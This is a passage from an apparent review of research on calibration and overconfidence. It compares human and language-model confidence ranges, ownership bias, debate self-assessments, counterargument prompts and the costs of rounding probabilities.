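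An older explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. By the same logic, people who are given a value and asked for a probability should start from 50% and end up underconfident. The 1976 review cites data from Pitz that showed overconfidence instead.

Random error plays a smaller part here than in the hard-easy effect. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that random variation in how wide people make their ranges can produce some overconfidence, but the main cause was that the ranges were consistently too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be. They also found that people did better when they gave the two ends separately, and suggested that a second question makes people think of more evidence, which would amount to a larger sample. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) found that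 people were more overconfident when they gave one 80% range than when they gave a lower bound and an upper bound, each at 90%, although the two requests are equivalent. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran had people give a probability for every slice of the possible values, which reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it.

It's also possible that people don't mean 90% when they give a "90% range". An essay on LessWrong, *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, cites a finding that people who had given 90% ranges thought, on average, that only six in ten of their ranges were right. Gigerenzer's students were similarly less confident about their total scores than about single answers. If people read the request as "give a sensible range", part of the measured bias is a misunderstanding. But misunderstanding can't explain all of the bias, because Moore and Healy report that 90% ranges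 contain the true value less than half the time, which is below even six in ten.

### Ranges from language models

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models had to give a range with a whole power of ten at each end. Across several small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranges that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time on average.

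Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its ranges held the answer, which was 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The coarse scale may explain some of this, because the model could not widen a range by less than a factor of ten. But Alpert and Raiffa's students, who had no such restriction, did no better when asked for the minimum and maximum possible values than when asked for a 98% range.

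Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. If the slice contains 65% of the probability, a 90% range drawn from it will contain 0.90 × 65%, or about 59%, and a 99% range will contain about 64%. That gives the nearly flat line they observed. The idea resembles the sampling explanation for people, since a few recalled examples also leave out the extremes. So far it mainly redescribes the pattern, because nobody has shown that models use such a slice.

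Larger and newer models do respond to the requested confidence level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that would later appear in the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search older news articles. Their 90% ranges contained the true figure from 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In a separate test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ranges at 80%, 90% and 95%. All three widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, so the share of ranges containing the true figure fell further below the requested level.

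The models also gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so width partly tracked the difficulty of the question. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true answer 68% of the time, compared with 75% when the prompt specified 90%. Much of the width therefore seems to come from a default for what a range looks like, which the requested level changes only a little. A model could have learned that default from human writing, where ranges are usually meant to inform the reader and an enormous one would be useless. No study has tested this by comparing base models with finished assistants.

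The narrowest ranges appear in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models for statistics about groups of people, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious or the average salary in a job. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

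The wording of the prompts may have made these results worse. At least some asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports normally covers only the error from sampling a limited number of people. A model that used the phrase in that sense would give a narrow range however little information it had about the subject. Some estimates were also far from the true value. On US health questions, the models' median answer was 18% and the true median was 40%, so a moderately wider range around 18% would still miss 40%.

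The two 2026 studies got different results on whether more reasoning helps. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, the share of Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the true value rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high, while GPT-5.1's share hardly changed. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly increase the share that contained the true value.

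### Correcting the ranges

Researchers can correct narrow ranges without changing the model. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth tends to fall outside the model's ranges. It then widens new ranges enough to contain the truth at the target rate. For example, if moving both ends of every range outward by three powers of ten would have captured 99% of the known answers, the method widens each new 99% range by the same amount.

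With this correction, FermiEval's models came close to their targets at every level. The ranges also scored better on a measure that penalises both width and misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

Here α is the permitted share of misses, so at the 99% level each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds as much to the score as 200 units of width. Lower scores are better. The correction reduced the average score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, so the smaller penalties for misses more than offset the extra width.

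Hobor and colleagues also got close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject, but they had to make the ranges much wider. They describe the expansion as two to five times. Under their formula, however, the corrected range extends two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate, so its total width is four to ten times the original.

The method works only if new questions resemble the ones with known answers. Its guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so ranges could still be too narrow on some topics and too wide on others. In Epstein and colleagues' version, every range at a given confidence level widens by the same amount, much as students might learn to widen their ranges without learning which quantities they know least about.

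### Comparing people and models

Nobody in these studies gave people and models the same questions. The closest available comparison is between results at similar levels:

| Range requested | People: share that held the truth | Models: share that held the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 50%, general knowledge | 63%, GPT-4o-mini on estimation questions; 62–79%, 11 models on news figures |
| 98% or 99% | 54–79%, Alpert and Raiffa's students before practice | 65%, small models on estimation questions |

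Models look somewhat better than people at the 90% level and about the same at the higher level. The difference at 90% could easily arise because the models in the news study could search for relevant articles, while the people in the early experiments had only their memories. The range of 9–44% for population statistics also shows how much results for models vary from one kind of quantity to another.

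No published study seems to have tested whether models, like people, are less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. A result from LifeEval, where the prompt fixes the range, suggests that they might be. Models were overconfident by only 7 points on average, far less than the shortfalls in this section. But that average combines overconfidence about narrow ranges with underconfidence about wide ones, and the models and questions differed from those that produced the shortfalls.

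For the other result, Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the token probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible power of ten on FermiEval. These ranges held the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level, compared with 63% and 64% for the ranges the model wrote when asked. The token probabilities therefore covered more of the plausible answers, but at the 90% level their ranges had a worse interval score than the written ones. Token probabilities are not stated probabilities, so this comparison differs from the one Hansson and colleagues made with people.

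A researcher could easily test this directly by collecting a model's 90% ranges, showing each one to the same model in a new conversation, and asking for the probability that it contains the true figure. If the answer is again about 90%, the ranges match the model's stated confidence, and that confidence is too high. If the answer is closer to 65%, asking for a range causes much of the error, and users would do better to propose a range themselves and ask how likely it is to contain the true figure.

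## Confidence in one's own answer, before and after giving it

People are more overconfident about a range they have produced than about one they only have to judge. Choosing an answer to an ordinary question may have a similar effect, because people tend to think of reasons why their choice is right. Psychologists have tested this by making people write down reasons against their answers. Researchers can test models more directly, by changing whether an answer appears to be the model's own or someone else's.

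### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers two sets of two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set, people chose an answer and stated the probability that it was correct. For the second, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7.

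Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, partly because confidence dropped (from 72.0% to 69.7%) and partly because more answers were right (66.9%, up from 62.9%). The calibration term of the Brier score fell from 0.022 to 0.005. People in the 11-session training course had improved by roughly the same amount, but these volunteers had received no feedback.

A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Two hundred new volunteers answered some questions in the ordinary way. For the other questions, they chose an answer, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each before stating a probability.

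| Reason requested | Overconfidence (points), without → with | Calibration term, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Of these changes, only the better calibration of people who wrote a reason against their answer was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one adds nothing. Extra effort is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too and didn't significantly improve calibration. It is less certain that writing only a contrary reason works better than writing one of each, because the calibration term fell by 0.006 in both groups.

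Under the proposed mechanism, a person first searches memory until they choose an answer, then reviews the evidence to decide how confident to be, largely ignoring whatever counts against the choice. Ratings from the first experiment support this. Stated probability had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but about zero with the strength of the first reason against it.

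Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing contrary reasons helps, even if those reasons have little influence, because it lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. Resolution did rise in the first experiment, from 0.009 to 0.018, but not significantly. The question itself may also cause some of the bias, since asking how likely an answer is to be right draws attention to reasons why it would be.

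Psychologists call this remedy "considering the opposite", and it works on other biases too. People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened greatly reduced this hindsight bias, while warning them about it or urging them to work harder did not. Asking separately for the two ends of a range, which Soll and Klayman found to help, may work in a similar way.

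### Whose answer it appears to be

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these labels to test for what they call ownership bias. They put the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every answer option in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

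Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. On a percentage scale, the average difference was 18 points, ranging from 1.5 for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. When the models chose from a list of phrases running from "very low" to "very high", the average difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11 points on the percentage scale and 22 with the phrases. The six models' average difference on the percentage scale was smaller for a set of mathematics problems (10 points) and a set of questions about common misconceptions (8 points).

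Some extra confidence in an answer the model has already given would make sense in a normal conversation, because a model's real answers are right more often than options picked at random. In this experiment, an option's appearance in the model's turn was not evidence that it was right, because the researchers had put all four options there equally often. The wording on the percentage scale also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

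Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether Gemma 3 12B would change answers it had chosen itself. The model answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then had a chance to reconsider with its first answer either visible or hidden. In most versions, it also saw advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer that no advice contradicted. Researchers can't run this test on people, because people remember their first answers.

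Advice that contradicted Gemma lowered its confidence, measured by token probability, by more than Bayes' rule would justify given the adviser's stated accuracy. The people in Koriat and colleagues' study gave contrary reasons almost no weight. This may not be a real difference between models and people, because the people had to think up the objections themselves, while Gemma got them from an adviser.

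Models sometimes rate another model's work above their own when nothing marks which is theirs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate whether patches (proposed software fixes) would work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from other companies' models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches worked more often, which may explain part of both results. The models were also overconfident about each other's patches, so ownership can't fully explain their overconfidence.

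### Confidence and commitment

If stated confidence rises because an answer is the model's own, it may partly measure the model's tendency to stand by that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by first having the model answer a question and state its confidence. A later prompt showed the model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice until after it had stated its confidence.

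Kumaran then calculated two AUROC figures from the same stated confidence. One measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. He tested eight models, four of them reasoning models, on up to four question sets each. The figure for the later decision was higher by 0.16 on average. When he used token probabilities instead of stated confidence, the two figures were about the same.

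This gap alone is weak evidence, because it could appear even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of being right. If a model withheld every answer below 60%, for example, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for confidence given on a scale of labelled categories. The median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

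So stated confidence seems to partly reflect a tendency to commit to an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about its own accuracy. That is less plausible for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports the conclusion by showing that the internal components that inflate stated confidence respond to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

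The result resembles the human one, in which people based their confidence on the case for their chosen answer and ignored the case against it. But Kumaran tested no people, and people who are about to say "I don't know" probably also state lower confidence on answers that turn out to be right. The bias therefore runs in the same direction in people and models, but whether it is larger in one than the other is unknown.

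### Both sides expect to win

Debates can test for overconfidence without an answer key, because only one side can win. If two debaters are well calibrated, their average stated chance of winning must be 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes 60 policy debates among ten models. As each three-round debate went on, the models privately stated their chances of winning.

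Debaters' average estimate of their chances of winning rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the last round. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. The rise is harder to justify than the high start. A debater might reasonably expect to face a weak opponent, but both sides then read the same speeches, and anything that raises one side's chances should lower the other's.

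Models were just as prone to growing more confident when they debated copies of themselves, with their average estimate of their chance of winning rising from 64% to 75%. When the prompt told them that this chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% and still rose to 57%. Human debaters gave themselves a 65% chance on average, so they also favoured their own side, though by less than the models did.

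Koriat and colleagues' mechanism could produce this pattern, since every round gives a debater more arguments for its own side. But the task also requires debaters to argue one-sidedly, and people arguing a case rarely admit in writing that the other side is winning. Imitation of such writing would therefore explain the debate results equally well.

### Estimates before and after a test

After finishing a test, people have a chance to notice that it went badly. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with chatbots on three tasks at Carnegie Mellon University. They guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions, and answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, for which nobody could look up the answers. After a short practice round with feedback, everyone estimated how many they would get right. They estimated again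 at the end, without knowing their score.

| Estimate before → after (number right) | Sketches, out of 20 | Trivia, out of 22 | University, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
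| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

People's average estimate fell on every task, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's rose or stayed about the same. The most striking case is Gemini, which recognised fewer than one in 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right.

The human improvement may simply come from people lowering their estimates after a test that felt hard, which helps only if they started too high. On the trivia questions, people's first estimate was about right, and lowering it left them underconfident, with a final estimate below the 11 that guessing would give. The size of the average person's error fell clearly on the sketches, marginally on the university questions and not at all on the trivia. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) also found that people lowered their estimates after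 taking a test. This fits Moore and Healy's prediction that people combine what they expected with how the test seemed to go.

The models also differed from one another. Claude Haiku lowered its estimates on both tests, which made them more accurate. Claude Sonnet raised its estimates, bringing them closer to its score on the trivia but pushing them above its score on the university questions. Cash and colleagues think people learn from cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models lack these cues. A simpler reason may be that, by the end of the test, the conversation contained the confidence the model had stated for each answer. If the model added up those inflated numbers, it would get an inflated total. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and repeated runs of one model are much less independent than different people.

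Newer models become less confident as they work, but their doubts are a poor guide to whether they will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 difficult programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 35%, 22% and 27% of them. A separate instance of each model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success.

| Mean estimate of success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters |
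|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, though Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. When another run of the model then reviewed the finished patch, its average estimate was between 61% and 77%. Seeing a plausible patch seems to have raised the reviewers' confidence, much as choosing an answer raises people's confidence in it.

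People and models are least alike in how their confidence changes after answering. Both favour an answer once they have it, but people usually become less sure of themselves after a hard test, while models only sometimes do. Even for people, the evidence that experience makes their estimates more accurate is mixed.

### Whether counterarguments help models

Asking models to consider the opposite reduces their overconfidence. In the debate study, when a prompt asked models to think about why the opponent could win, their confidence rose only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, compared with 10 or 11 points in the other versions. The prompt didn't remove their initial overconfidence, so both sides still expected to win.

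Kaddour and colleagues got a larger effect by telling reviewers to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch worked. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points, though all three models remained overconfident. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but it failed. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out a required field.

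To see whether the prompt helped models tell good patches from bad ones, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on each.

| Fall in confidence (points) | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

GPT became less confident about everything, like the people in the training experiments who learned to state lower numbers. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the results worked much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on the patches that failed, as a user would want, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

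Presenting a model's answer as someone else's can also reduce the model's bias toward it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's turn before asking for confidence, which reduced expected calibration error by 0.18 on average on the percentage scale. Much of that improvement probably comes from lower confidence ratings alone. Each question had four options and one right answer, so the ratings for the four options should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The answer-free method of Xu and colleagues, which removes the answer that could bias the model, also worked partly by lowering confidence across the board.

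Counterarguments therefore seem to help models much as they help people, by lowering excessive confidence. The evidence that they help identify which answers to doubt is weaker. For models, it is also less clear that the counterarguments themselves are responsible, rather than the extra effort. Koriat and colleagues could rule out effort because writing supporting reasons had no effect. But the reviewers who looked for bugs took nearly twice as many steps as the ordinary ones, and no group spent the same effort looking for signs that the patch was right.

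## Why people give round probabilities, and what rounding costs

Most of the probabilities people give are round numbers. A round number can stand for a range of beliefs, so someone who says 70% may mean 68%. People can also give a round number when they have no belief about the probability at all. Calibration research usually takes the stated number at face value.

The clearest evidence of rounding comes from surveys that let people answer with any whole number. The Health and Retirement Study, which questions older Americans every two years, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analysed the answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that multiples of 5 made up more than 92% of the answers to every question. An even spread would put about a fifth of the answers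 on multiples of 5, since they are 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

| Answer | Living to 75 | Mutual funds rising over the next year | Paying $8,000 or more in medical costs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 20% | 9% | 26% |
| 50 | 22% | 25% | 8% |
| 25 or 75 | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Another multiple of 10 | 39% | 38% | 42% |
| Another multiple of 5 | 5% | 4% | 13% |
| Any other number | 1% | 1% | 7% |
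| No answer | 4% | 16% | 1% |

(The columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

In each survey, between 4% and 6% of people used only 0, 50 and 100. Giustinelli and colleagues cite a 1997 observation by Dominitz and Manski that most people round less coarsely, to the nearest 5.

People also round less near the ends of the scale. On the question about living to 75, four times as many people chose 5, 15, 85 or 95 as chose 35, 45, 55 or 65. About half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends than in the middle, and about 5% did the opposite.

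Practised forecasters give finer numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied forecasts from a tournament on world politics. Of these, 49% were multiples of 10 and 25% were other multiples of 5, so about a quarter were numbers such as 63% or 2%.

### Experiments that allowed only round numbers

Many early calibration studies can't show whether people prefer round numbers, because participants could choose only round numbers or broad bands. Joe Adams's 1957 experiment with flashed words allowed only eleven values, all multiples of 10. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, a 1958 study of 12,635 weather predictions also used eleven values, and a 1951 study of rain forecasts used six. In hearing experiments around 1960, listeners rated their confidence using five or six broad bands.

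Some researchers still impose round numbers on purpose. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India in which people put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely an event was. This forced them to round to the nearest 10% but made the task easier.

A coarse scale can still carry a lot of information. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions that he had weighted by how confident he was in each. The predictions he considered almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those with normal probability 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%.

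Rounding also can't explain much of the overconfidence in the early experiments. On a scale of eleven values, someone who is 96% sure has to choose between 90% and 100%, so we should expect some errors at 100%. But if people round to the nearest 10% and are otherwise well calibrated, no more than 5% of their answers at 100% should be wrong. In the experiments that Koriat and colleagues summarised, about 20% of those answers were wrong.

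### Imprecise beliefs and polite approximations

Perhaps people round because their beliefs are no more precise than the numbers they give. Someone may feel that rain is likely but have no basis for choosing between 70% and 74%. Giustinelli and colleagues describe an extreme version of this idea, due to Lillard and Willis, in which a person considers a range of possible probabilities, finds the most plausible one, and reports whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is closest to it.

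People could also have a finer number in mind and round it for the listener's benefit. In conversation, a round number signals an approximation. A friend who thinks there is a 37% chance she'll be late might say "about 40%", because the exact figure would invite the question of how she knows it isn't 36%. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason for using phrases instead of numbers, writing that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues).

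It is hard to tell these reasons apart from the answers alone. In the survey of older Americans, people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. They may have had more precise beliefs, or they may just have been more comfortable with numbers. People over 80 rounded the most. On questions about health and the economy, people in their sixties rounded less than people in their fifties, and Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that they may have had more direct experience of these subjects. This also suggests that people round less when they know more about the subject.

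A simple version of either account doesn't explain why people give finer answers near 0 and 100. If people had a fixed habit of speaking in tens, or sorted probabilities into ten equal categories, they would round equally everywhere. They may take more care near the ends because differences there matter more. An event with a 5% chance is five times as likely as one with a 1% chance, while chances of 50% and 54% lead to much the same decisions.

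Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in 1976 that people act as though they can distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they can. On that view, the problem is too much precision, and a person who rounds to the nearest 10% is being realistic.

### When 50 means "no idea"

When surveys asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, far too many said 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they have no idea. The excess disappeared when people saw a scale with explicit response options instead of a blank to fill in. The new format gave them no information about breast cancer, so the people who said 50 had probably never believed that the chance was 50%.

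People who answer 50% because they don't know can badly distort a survey's average, even if there are only some of them. Suppose a risk is 3%, and 80% of people say so, while the other 20% don't know and say 50%. The average answer is then 12.4%, and the public seems to overestimate the risk about fourfold.

In the Health and Retirement Study, the share of people who answered 50 ranged from 2% on a question about receiving money from others to 34% on one about whether the stock market would rise in the next year. People know more about their own families than about the market, so the difference fits the view that people often answer 50 when they have no idea. But an even chance is also a reasonable guess about the stock market, so some of those answers must have been real estimates. In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, Gouret (2016) used questions whose format let him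 estimate how much people had rounded, and found that most of the 50s and many other multiples of 10 were gross approximations.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked them directly whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

### Working out how coarsely a person rounds

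A single survey answer of "30%" doesn't show whether the person means exactly 30% or anything from 25% to 35%. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed using a person's answers to other questions to infer how much that person rounds. They assume that a person rounds to the nearest 10 if all of that person's answers are multiples of 10 and at least one is not 0, 50 or 100. They then treat an answer of 30 as a range from 25 to 35. If a person has used only 0, 50 and 100, an answer of 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75.

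The method depends on people having stable rounding habits, and they seem to. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into categories by the most precise kind of number they had used. From one survey to the next, about 80% stayed in the same category or moved to an adjacent one, and the figure was almost as high over twelve years.

Giustinelli and colleagues then refined the method by treating the ends of the scale separately from the middle. If a person answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about money, the 2010 method would classify them as always rounding to the nearest 5, based on the 5 and the 85. The newer method classifies them as rounding to the nearest 5 only below 25 and above 75, and to the nearest 10 in between, based on the 30 and the 60.

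| Answer | Range under the 2010 method | Range under the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5–7.5 | 2.5–7.5 |
| 30 | 27.5–32.5 | 25–35 |
| 60 | 57.5–62.5 | 55–65 |
| 85 | 82.5–87.5 | 82.5–87.5 |

The newer method also requires at least two fine answers before it classes someone as a fine rounder, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it and only makes the analysis less precise.

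Researchers who ignore rounding can draw the wrong conclusion. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who both round to the nearest 25%. One thinks she has a 40% chance of living past 75, the other thinks she has a 60% chance, and the second works more hours as a result. Both say 50%, so a researcher might conclude that the second likes working more. If their beliefs were instead 37% and 38%, they would say 25% and 50%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that a large difference in expectations had hardly any effect on hours.

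The method works less well for people who use 50 to mean "no idea". If such a person has answered 30 and 70 elsewhere, the method treats their 50 as a belief between 45% and 55%, although they may have no number in mind. Answer patterns also can't show why someone rounds, so Manski and Molinari wanted surveys to ask people how much they had rounded and why, and Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people give a range if they prefer.

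### The cost of a rounded probability

Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and a person states *r*. With probability *p* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is r². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first term, p(1 − p), is the best possible expected score, obtained by stating the true chance. Stating *r* instead adds (p − r)².

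When a person rounds the true chance *p* to the nearest 5%, the stated probability *r* is at most 2.5 percentage points away, so rounding adds at most 0.025² = 0.000625 to the expected Brier score. If the true chances are spread evenly, rounding adds a third of that on average, or about 0.0002.

| Rounding to | Largest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 5% | 0.000625 | 0.0002 |
| Nearest 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
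| Nearest 25% | 0.0156 | 0.0052 |
| 0%, 50% or 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |

Overconfidence worsens the expected score much more than rounding does. A person who says 90% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected score, 144 times the most that rounding to the nearest 5% can add. Saying 50% to mean "no idea" can be even worse, adding 0.47², or about 0.22, if the true chance is 3%.

Rounding reduces resolution, a separate part of the Brier score from calibration, because cases with different probabilities get the same number. A preference for round numbers is not in itself a calibration error, except very close to 0% and 100%. If a well-calibrated person says 70% for everything between 67.5% and 72.5%, about 70% of those answers will still be right, so the calibration curve will still follow the diagonal.

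These figures assume that the person knew the true chance before rounding. If their original numbers were off, rounding reduces accuracy by about the same amount on average, as long as it moves numbers away from the truth as often as towards it.

The Brier score makes rounding look harmless near the ends of the scale too, but for some purposes it isn't. Chances of 2% and 0.1% both round to zero, although the first event is twenty times as likely as the second. An insurer who treated them as equal would soon be in trouble. The logarithmic score is stricter about this. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened:

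penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Rounding 52.5% to 50% adds only about 0.001 to the expected penalty. Rounding 2% to 0% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but it makes the expected logarithmic penalty infinite, because an event given a 0% chance still happens 2% of the time.

### Rounding the forecasts of experienced forecasters

Words are usually less precise than round numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

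Friedman and colleagues, who tell this story, measured how such wording affects the accuracy of forecasts. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions, and rounded them to match three ways US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. One official scale has seven phrases, running from "remote" to "almost certain". Analysts also speak of low, moderate and high confidence, which makes three levels. Expressions such as "we assess" imply only that something is more likely than not, which makes two. The researchers divided the probability scale into seven, three or two equal parts and moved every forecast to the middle of its part. With three parts, for instance, everything above 67% became 83%.

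| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Seven parts | Three parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 6% worse | 15% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3% worse | 18% worse | 49% worse |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 2% worse | 12% worse | 31% worse |

The best forecasters lost the most from rounding, as expected if their forecasts contained more information. But the percentages for superforecasters make the losses seem larger than they were. A forecast of 99% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding it to the middle of the top seventh of the scale, about 93%, raises the score to 0.0051, a fiftyfold increase but a loss of only 0.005. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentages. On the median question, superforecasters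 lost 10%, 55% and 142%.

The formula for rounding loss can be used to check the results for everyone. If forecasts were calibrated and evenly spread, rounding them into seven equal parts would add about 0.0017 to the average score, or 1%, and rounding them into two parts would add 0.021, or 14%. The actual losses were larger, probably because many forecasts were near the ends of the scale, far from the middle of any part; 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues did not test rounding to the nearest 5%, but the formula suggests that it would make the scores in the table only 0.1% to 0.2% worse.

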